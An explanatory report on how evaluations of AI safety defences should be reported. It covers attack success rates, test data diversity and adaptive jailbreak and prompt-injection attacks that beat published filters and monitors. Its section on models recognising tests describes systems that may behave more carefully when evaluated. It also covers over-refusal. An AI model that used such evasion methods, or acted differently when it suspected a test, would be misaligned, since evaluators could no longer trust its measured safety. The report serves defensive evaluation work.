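# Minimum reporting standards for evaluations of AI defences

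## What a defence evaluation measures

In AI safety, a defence is anything a developer adds to an AI system to stop it from behaving harmfully, such as by helping a user build a weapon. A defence evaluation tests how well the defence works. Testers send the system requests it should refuse, many reworded or disguised to get past the defence, and count how often it gives harmful help anyway. They usually report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate. That percentage depends on which requests they sent, how hard they tried, what they counted as harmful and how long they continued each conversation. Reports often omit some of these details.

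Most of the systems concerned are large language models, which generate text in response to text, and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that also takes actions, such as sending e-mails or running code.

### Defences and the people who test them

A developer can put a defence in several places. In safety training, the developer trains the model itself further on examples until it tends to refuse harmful requests. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads each request first and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous. An output filter checks the answer in the same way before the user sees it. A monitor follows a whole conversation, or the actions of an agent, and raises an alarm or halts the system when something looks wrong. A commercial chatbot may have all of these, and then a test of the finished product won't show which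 of them stopped an attack.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nobody can yet prove how much protection the main families of language-model defence give, from training against known attacks to external filters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from testing, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues find it unsurprising that the first evaluations of some defences overestimated them.

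The people who build a defence are usually the first to test it. Companies test their own products, and academic researchers who propose a defence in a paper generally test it in the same paper. Outsiders test it later, if at all. Some of them work for governments. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a network of government institutes with ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable than leading US models to attacks that hijack an agent.

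### One evaluation, step by step

A 2026 evaluation by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, shows the usual steps. It concerned jailbreaks, attacks that use the wording of a request to get an answer the system would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the details.

The testers chose 264 harmful requests, spread evenly over eleven kinds of harm such as violent crime, defamation and privacy violations. They then rewrote the requests using twelve attack techniques already known from research papers and practitioners' reports. They ran eight systems on both the original and rewritten requests and collected the answers. They left one technique out of the final figures because the automatic judging could not handle it.

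A judge, which can be a person or a model, then decides which answers were harmful. Reading thousands of answers is slow and costly, so most testers use a language model. Maple and colleagues used several models together, gave them a written standard, and compared their verdicts with those of human raters. The models tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Rando and colleagues describe a cruder version of this error, in which the judge counts every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless.

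With the verdicts in hand, the attack success rate is a division: harmful answers over attempts. Across the eight systems, 11.08% of the answers to plain requests were unsafe, against 18.65% of the answers to attacked ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap and define it as

$$RG = NVR_{baseline} - NVR_{attack}$$

where NVR is the share of answers that did not violate the standard. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points. For the three smallest systems it was about 21 points, a figure that Maple and colleagues treat as preliminary because the sample was so small.

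The MLCommons comparison keeps the system fixed and varies the attack. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester has to do the reverse and run the same attacks on the system with and without the defence. The version without the defence is the comparison system.

Testers can calculate an attack success rate per attempt or per goal. Suppose they take 100 harmful requests, attack each one ten times, and get 40 harmful answers from the 1,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt is 4%. But an attacker with ten tries at each request reached 40% of the goals if the 40 answers belong to 40 different requests, and 4% if they all belong to the same four. If a report gives "4%" without the unit, readers can't tell which of these happened.

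The last step is to repeat the test on benign requests, which the system ought to answer, and measure the over-refusal rate, meaning how many it refuses or needlessly restricts. This rate is needed because a system can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests. A system that refuses everything never gives harmful help, but Maple and colleagues call it "vacuously safe". In their results, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, although attacks are supposed to weaken them. This may be a milder case of the same problem, if these systems had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. The systems may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judges may have erred, and the attack figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

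### "From 60% to 4%"

Suppose a company announces that its defence cuts attack success from 60% to 4%. A customer would need to know much more before relying on that claim.

Data diversity is how widely the test requests vary in topic, wording, language, explicitness and source. If testers use fifty blunt requests in English, all on related subjects, a filter that reacts to a few alarming words might catch nearly all of them but miss the same requests in politer language or in Portuguese.

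Attack diversity covers how many different mechanisms the testers tried, with what effort, and whether they adapted the attacks to the defence. The 60% shows that the attacks worked on the undefended system. The company may have collected them for that reason, trained the defence on them, and then tested it on the same attacks, in which case the 4% shows only that the defence stops attacks it was trained on. The attempt budget is the number of tries, or the amount of money or time, allowed for each goal. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. Real attackers adapt routinely, which NIST gives as the reason security evaluations have to keep changing.

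Data diversity and attack diversity are easy to confuse, because adding prompts can improve either one, or neither. Maple and colleagues distinguish them by separating the hazard, which is the harm that might result, from the attack, which is the means of causing it. A thousand prompts that apply one trick to many subjects test many hazards but only one attack.

An evaluation's results depend on its policy target, the written definition of correct behaviour against which the judge scores responses. Developers disagree about what should count as a failure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copyright. Some benchmarks count verbatim reproduction of a protected text as a security failure, but some developers never set out to prevent it. Their models score badly on those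 benchmarks even though no one has defeated a defence. The definition matters just as much for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and for people in distress, for whom a bare refusal may be the wrong answer even though it contains nothing harmful.

Finally, each evaluation has an interaction horizon, which is the length and scope of the interaction tested, measured in turns, sessions, accounts or agent actions. A defence that examines one message at a time may do well when each test consists of one message, but fail to stop a user who approaches the same goal in ten small steps. The stated scope of the MLCommons benchmark is limited to single text messages, and excludes longer conversations, images and agents that use tools.

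Even with these four items, the customer still doesn't know whether the 4% refers to attempts or goals, who the judge was, how large the sample was, whether the 60% came from a fair comparison system, or what happened to ordinary users' requests. But the four items establish what the test measured. Without them, a better judge or a larger sample would make the result more exact, but the customer still wouldn't know what it meant.

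### The same trouble with image classifiers

Researchers had already faced many of these problems with image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In the early 2010s they found that small alterations to a picture could make a classifier give the wrong name. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples and began to build defences against them.

Evaluations of such defences kept going wrong, even though they should have been easy. A typical test let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, which a computer can check. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) recounts that several hundred papers proposed defences within a few years, and that other researchers quickly broke most of them. According to Schwinn and colleagues,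 these researchers often used standard attacks that were already available when the defence came out.

Defences are hard to evaluate partly because security is a claim about the worst case. To show that a defence works, its builder would have to show that no attack gets through, but a test can only try some attacks. Average performance on random inputs is little help, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

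Builders also assumed that their defence worked when an attack on it failed. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of which small change to the picture would raise the classifier's error fastest. Some defences disturbed that calculation, and the attacks stopped working. But pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them by another method.

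Carlini and colleagues responded with a checklist for builders of defences. It includes stating a threat model (the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker the defence is supposed to stop), trying adaptive attacks, describing every attack with its settings, releasing the code, and reporting accuracy on unaltered pictures. Reporting this accuracy serves roughly the same purpose as reporting over-refusal for chatbots. The checklist also includes sanity checks. For example, if giving the attacker more freedom does not raise the success rate, the attack is probably flawed.

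*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns against treating its checklist as a certificate. It calls the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the first entry tells readers not to follow the list mindlessly. Each item was included because the researchers knew of several evaluations that had failed in a way it would have exposed. The caution was reasonable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defences' developers had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the evaluations had not been strong enough to support the claims, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

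Language models lack most of the features that made the image problem tractable. An attacker may type anything, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Some of the sanity checks used for images also fail. An attacker who can alter a picture without limit can always fool a classifier, so a test in which that attacker fails must contain a mistake. But Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that automated attacks on language models often failed even without any constraint, unless people did considerable manual work. A low attack success rate could therefore come from a weak attack as easily as from a strong defence.

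Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) state the problem most directly for language models in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups introduce so much noise that attacks and defences at times cannot be compared fairly, which slows progress. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, likewise describes evaluations as fragmented and often lacking reproducible protocols.

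### Disclosure and passing marks

A standard for defence evaluations could set requirements for reporting or for performance. A reporting standard specifies what the testers must disclose, such as the attempt budget or the languages of the test requests. A performance standard specifies what score the defence must achieve, such as an attack success rate below 5%. A very poor defence can satisfy a reporting standard if the testers report honestly how they got the result. A narrow test can also satisfy it if they state clearly how narrow the test was.

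A performance standard has little force unless the test is also specified. If a regulator required an attack success rate below 5% but left the test open, a developer could comply by choosing requests that are easier to block or by allowing fewer tries. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that without a threat model, which states the attacker a defence is meant to stop, the claim that the defence works is either impossible or trivial to disprove.

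As of early December 2026, no official body has issued the four items as a single standard. The nearest official documents cover other kinds of test or are still in preparation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices, including some for reporting results, but the draft is about automated benchmarks in general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which the government institutes completed in July, excludes safeguard testing and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

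NIST published two more drafts in November. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations that later standards can use. NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) covers studies of how much an AI system helps a person carry out a task. NIST abbreviates "super intelligence" as "SI".

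Two projects from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC come closer to the subject. ISO/IEC 42119-7 covers red teaming, including how to document and report the findings. ISO/IEC 42119-8, which ISO lists as under development, covers the testing of systems that generate text. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) gives reproducible and comparable results as one of the aims of 42119-8.

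## The requests used as test data

Testers cannot try every harmful request, so they choose a sample and use the attack success rate on it to estimate how well the defence will do on the rest. The score therefore depends partly on data diversity, meaning the mix of topics, wording, explicitness (how openly a request states the harmful aim), languages, lengths and sources.

Most researchers take their requests from a few public sets. Beyer and colleagues found that the common ones typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. HarmBench, for example, has 400 and StrongREJECT has 313. Researchers often test on only part of a set, usually to save computing time, and Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 159, 100, 50 or as few as 40 prompts. Often the papers explain the selection poorly or not at all, so readers can't tell whether the researchers drew the prompts at random or dropped the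 ones that got past the defence.

A set's effective sample size can also be smaller than its stated size, because some prompts are nearly the same. AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets, has 520 prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates and had 207 left. If a set contains ten versions of one request, a defence that stops that request is credited ten times.

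### Topics, sources and length

A test set can only reveal failures on the topics it includes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

Adding more attacks does not make up for having too few prompts per topic. The benchmark *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 attack methods with 29 defences, but it has 342 harmful prompts across 12 topics, an average of fewer than 30 per topic. An overall score can also hide a defence's weakness on one topic. If 5% of the prompts concern fraud and the defence fails on every one, the overall attack success rate rises by at most five percentage points.

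The topic of a request may matter less for some defences than for others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models from five developers on 18 kinds of harm and found that a model that refuses one kind generally refuses the others. The pattern was clear on their main dataset but borderline on a second one. It also concerns refusals by the models themselves, whereas a separate filter built to catch requests about biological weapons could do well on that topic and miss fraud entirely.

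Testers can write requests by hand, generate them with a language model or collect them from real conversations. A writer who tries drafts on one model and keeps only those that succeed against it will make that model look worse than other models. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a benchmark of national-security requests in English and Korean, by having their writers switch models for each new prompt.

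Generated requests take less work to produce, but the generator may refuse to write the most harmful ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used a language model to reword harmful requests and had to exclude the most sensitive categories because the model refused to write them. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real chats, such as WildChat, for users who wanted harmful information and for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused.

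If the harmful examples in a set are usually longer than the harmless ones, a filter can score well by reacting to length. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for filters that read a model's answers. They used a language model to turn 1,000 unsafe answers into safe ones of the same length, tone and structure, so the filters had little except content to distinguish them by.

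### Alarming words and open intent

Many test prompts state the harmful aim in words that a real attacker would probably avoid. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench as highly repetitive, and Golchin and Wetter found that phrases such as "without getting caught" recur throughout AdvBench and HarmBench. A defence may be reacting to these phrases more than to the harm.

Golchin and Wetter tested this by having a language model rewrite the prompts without the telltale phrases while keeping their aim. They sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 3.86% for the original prompts and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rates were 10.55% and 79.10%.

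These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because the rewriting also moved scenarios into games or fictional worlds, which is itself a familiar jailbreak technique.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares existing public prompts without rewriting them. The researchers sorted the prompts into four groups of 120, according to whether the request was harmful and whether it contained an alarming word. In their regression, a harmful aim multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 170, and an alarming word multiplied them by about 9. However, the harmful prompts without alarming words still stated their aim openly, such as one that asked about committing insider trading. The comparison therefore shows the effect of leaving out a few words, but gives little evidence about requests that only hint at their purpose.

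Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public sets and turned each into three versions: a blunt one, a direct one, and an indirect one that implies the aim without stating it. Two language models checked that the aim stayed the same across the three versions, and two people confirmed this. Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

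Karne ran the same requests through seven monitors. Four were text guards, a kind of input filter. The other three (two probes and a method called Latent Guard) checked Gemma's internal activity for signs of harm. To make the monitors equally strict, Karne set each one to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The last column of the table gives the number of requests that reached Gemma unflagged, out of the 344 that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version.

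| Monitor | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |

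As the wording softened, every monitor flagged fewer requests and Gemma answered more. On the indirect versions, the monitors' flag rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests Gemma refused as for requests it answered. Flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway, so a test made up of blunt requests overstates how much a monitor adds.

Karne had two graders compare Gemma's answers with what the original requests had asked for, to check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that Gemma was right to answer. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests. The main results also held on a second model, though all the requests were single messages in English.

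### Languages

The common test sets are mostly in English. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that testing in other languages is difficult because the researchers need to speak them and the models used as judges were trained mostly on English.

Early results suggested that a test in English would make a defence look too good. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which attackers who translated their requests got past GPT-4's defences 79% of the time. The paper's own test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found a smaller gap between English and other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. Software did both the translating and the judging, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, though some of the most striking results were in Yoruba.

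Newer and larger studies do not all agree. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, and 22 of the configurations, including all of Grok's, failed most often in English. The 61 configurations are only 16 models run at different settings, so the result covers fewer separate systems than it seems to. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether poor comprehension of the other languages explained this difference, and found that it explained very little. GPT models often showed the older pattern, with the most failures in Swahili or Javanese.

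Lee and colleagues found that models generally produced less harmful material in Korean than in English. When they removed the jailbreak techniques from the prompts and asked for the same things directly, closed-weight models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-weight models were less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the first result may therefore have come from jailbreaks that worked less well after translation.

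An English score can be too high or too low for another language, so testers have to measure each language they make claims about. In Zhang and colleagues' data, translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences between languages, but a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results. Zhao and colleagues avoided translation by generating requests directly in 13 language settings from local regulations. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average.

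### Benign requests

The choice of benign requests affects the over-refusal rate in the same way. Karne retrained one of the text guards on requests with varied wording. The new version flagged 0.8% of ordinary harmless prompts but 9.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Reporting only the first figure would make the guard look almost free of over-refusal.

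Lee and colleagues wrote a benign partner for each harmful prompt, on the same topic and close to the limit of what a model should answer. These pairs show whether a defence can tell harmful requests from benign ones, although people may also disagree about the right answer near the limit. Evaluations also need ordinary requests, to show how often the defence would affect most users. Testing either kind of benign request takes fairly little compute. Beyer and colleagues point out that an over-refusal test needs only one answer per prompt, while many attacks need thousands of attempts.

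### Leakage between training and test data

If developers train a defence on the test requests or very similar ones, it may recognise them without being able to handle new ones. Beyer and colleagues warn that this problem, called leakage, makes a model look more robust than it is.

A random split does not prevent leakage. The developer shuffles all the examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. No example appears in both parts, but some test examples still closely resemble training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. The detector's accuracy was 100% on a random split, where 70.1% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example. When the researchers kept three types of attack out of training and tested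 mostly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the same problem across 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. He used AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher risk score than a random benign one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With a conventional random split, the AUC was 0.996. When he instead held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four language models he used.

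The classifiers seem to have partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so the source is often enough to classify a prompt. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts also showed a large gap, so balancing each dataset would not be enough.

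*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) finds similar clues in tests of agents, where the source of a record, a repeated template or the length of the interaction can predict the right verdict. To test whether a guard actually uses these clues, the researchers propose changing one clue while keeping the agent's action equally safe and equally authorised. If the guard's verdict changes, the clue influenced it.

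Reports should therefore say how the developers separated the two sets of data. There are several ways to do it, and each supports a different claim:

- **By request.** All versions of a request go into the same part. Karne did this when he trained on 450 of his series and tested on the other 197. It shows whether the defence can handle new requests of a familiar kind.
- **By source.** The developer trains on some datasets and tests on others. The names are not enough to show that two datasets are separate, since 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come straight from AdvBench.
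- **By topic.** The developer removes every request about fraud, for example, from the training data and then tests on fraud. This shows whether the defence works on harms it was not trained to stop.

Zhao and colleagues trained a filter on 31,000 examples from BabelSafe, and it beat 11 other filters on the remaining 20,000. Because the same process had produced both parts, this result is weak evidence of how well the filter handles requests from elsewhere. The filter also had the highest average score on six outside benchmarks, which is better evidence.

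Outside testers usually can't separate the test data from the training data themselves, because they don't know what a commercial model was trained on. They can state this limitation and use requests written after the model's release. Beyer and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish fixed training and test sets, and release new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter.

### When a model recognises the test

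A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the prompts. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the measured attack success rate will be too low. Repetitive prompts that no real user would write could make the test easier to detect.

The UK's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations look for misbehaviour by the model itself, so the rate may differ in tests that use harmful requests. The finding also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test.

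Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the attack success rate between attempts with and without such remarks. A model could detect signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of remarks is weak evidence that it detected none.

### The cost of large test sets

Large, varied test sets require a lot of computation, which is a common objection to them. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one well-known automated attack, at its usual settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model for a single prompt. *SoK* collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources but used only 100 harmful requests in its main experiment. Combined with many models, attacks and defences, those 100 requests still produced 166,200 outputs.

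A small set of prompts can be enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that needed only 50 prompts to show that its attacks succeeded very often. Small differences need larger sets. If half of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Using an unusual subset also makes more work for other researchers, who must rerun earlier defences on the same prompts to make a fair comparison.

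Beyer and colleagues propose that each dataset include a small, fixed development set alongside the full one. Researchers would test ideas on the small set and base their main claims on the full one. They admit that people might come to accept results from the small set as sufficient, so they want dataset makers to state which claims each set can support and reviewers to require the full set for important claims. A team that lacks the resources to run the full set can still publish its results if it labels them as development results.

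### What to report about the requests

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, version, and number of harmful and benign requests, before and after removing near-duplicates |
| Selection | Full set or development set; for any other subset, how the testers chose it and which requests it contains |
| Topics | Number of requests and result for each topic, and known gaps |
| Wording | Number of blunt, direct and indirect requests, with a result for each level |
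| Languages | Number of requests and result for each language, who wrote or translated them, and whether a fluent speaker checked them |
| Length | Typical length and range, separately for harmful and benign requests |
| Source | Hand-written, generated or from real use, and any model the writers used to try out drafts |
| Benign requests | Separate over-refusal rates for ordinary requests and for harmless ones that sound alarming |
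| Separation from training data | Datasets used in training, and whether the split was random or by request, source or topic; "unknown" where the testers cannot find out |
| Test recognition | Whether the testers looked for signs of it, how, and in what share of runs they found them |

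## The attacks and the effort behind them

Testers who say they used 40 attacks to try to get harmful requests past a defence could mean 40 different mechanisms, 40 attempts with one mechanism, or 40 attacks designed for that defence. A defence may stop 40 well-known mechanisms but fail against one designed for it, or stop the same attack 40 times and fail on the 200th attempt.

### Different mechanisms

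Some jailbreaks deceive the model about who is asking or why. Others disguise the request in a code or an image, or hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. Testers can turn one mechanism into many attacks by changing the story, the names or the wording. But these variants all exploit the same weakness, so a defence that stops one will probably stop most of the others, and testing twenty gives little more evidence than testing one.

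Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, offer a way to put a number on this. Their report, for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, treats each jailbreak as a combination of components. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u \sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

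where $w_v$ is a weight that depends on how likely jailbreak $v$ is to pass their tests, and $\rho_{uv}$ is the overlap between jailbreaks $u$ and $v$. If $n$ jailbreaks have equal weights and every pair has the same overlap $\rho$, this simplifies to $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$. Twenty jailbreaks with no overlap count as twenty, but with an overlap of 0.8 they count as about 1.2. The result depends on how the testers define a component, and two jailbreaks with no components in common may still exploit the same weakness.

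Counting attacks by name is even less reliable. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from 932 papers and found Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) under 29 different names. GCG is an automated search for text that makes a model comply.

Iyer and colleagues also checked which kinds of attack the public benchmarks test. They sorted 507 attack types into a grid with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. Then they marked the cells that three main benchmarks cover: HarmBench, which tests harmful answers, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents.

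| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images and other media | Instructions in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting harmful answers | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Stealing information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
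| Disrupting the service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 if the two partly covered cells are excluded. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells.

The 25% figure weights every cell equally, however many types of attack it contains. If each type counts equally instead, the benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the kinds of attack that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because, they argue, the amount of research on a kind of attack doesn't show how dangerous it is. Five cells contain none of the 507 types, so full coverage is not a realistic goal. A language model did most of the sorting, although human checkers agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 classifications.

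A single defence does not need to cover the whole grid. A company that sells a filter for harmful answers makes no claim about attacks that slow the service down. But its testers can mark the cells they tried, so a customer can see, for example, that nobody tested images.

A defence can also be strong against one attack mechanism and weak against another. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model that its developers trained to resist GCG. It held up fairly well against other attacks that, like GCG, push the model towards a fixed target response, but it remained vulnerable to an attack that relies much less on such a target and uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Testers who used only GCG and similar attacks would have concluded that R2D2 was robust in general.

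Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar weakness in a separate guard model. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. An automated search that recombined sentences succeeded on 74% of the requests with no safeguard and on 3% with the guard model. A second attack, which used a language model to rewrite the prompts, got past the same guard 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget. Vicuna is old and weakly trained to refuse, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Even so, changing the attack method got far more requests past this guard than the larger search budget did.

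### Attacks designed for the defence

Many researchers run a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks that worked against some earlier model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences add protective instructions to the prompt, train the model on attacks, use filters, or rely on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

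Nasr and colleagues ran part of this comparison on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injections against an agent that does office tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, the table compares AgentDojo's standard static attack with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Type | Gemini, static | Gemini, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
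| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret second run | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company could add a useless filter to this model, run the static attack and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%. On Gemini, the static attack never got past PIGuard or MELON, but the adapted attack did so 71% and 89% of the time, respectively.

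Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting reduced the adapted attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini. PIGuard was the strongest defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The attacker's knowledge also affected the results. On another model, Llama-3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description, the rate rose to 95%. In their tests of filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real customer might not be able to do. Evaluators should therefore state what the attacker knew and could observe.

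Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The participants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario but the search had only one run. Of the three participants who each tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Testers vary a lot in skill, so readers learn little from "we used human red-teamers" unless evaluators also report how many testers there were and how experienced they were.

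Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers extensive knowledge and computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows the design, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. One objection is that few real attackers have these resources. A customer may reasonably want a filter that stops casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can be useful for this.

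Static tests also take few resources and are easy to repeat across many models. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A bad result is good evidence of a weak defence, since attackers need only common techniques to beat it, but the test doesn't show what a determined attacker could do.

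AI products may not differ in whether someone can break their defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with leading AI companies, Davies describes a 100% success rate across frontier models, although safety work had made the attacks much harder. If every system eventually breaks, it is more useful to compare how much effort each one takes to break.

### The attempt budget

Suppose each attempt at a request has a probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent of each other. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

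$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 2%, the chance that at least one of $k$ = 50 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report attack success rates of 2% and 64% for the same defence.

However, a reader can't use the formula to convert a published 2% into the result for 50 attempts. The published figure is usually an average over many requests, and some requests are much easier to get through than others. The table shows three defences tested on 100 requests each, all with the same average.

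| Chance of success on each attempt | Average per attempt | Requests broken within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | About 64 |
| 50% for four requests, zero for the other 96 | 2% | 4 |
| 100% for two requests, zero for the other 98 | 2% | 2 |

In the last case, two requests always break and the rest never do, so more attempts don't change the result. The correct calculation applies the formula to each request and then averages the results. If attempts are independent, the correct answer is at least the overall average and at most the value the formula gives for that average.

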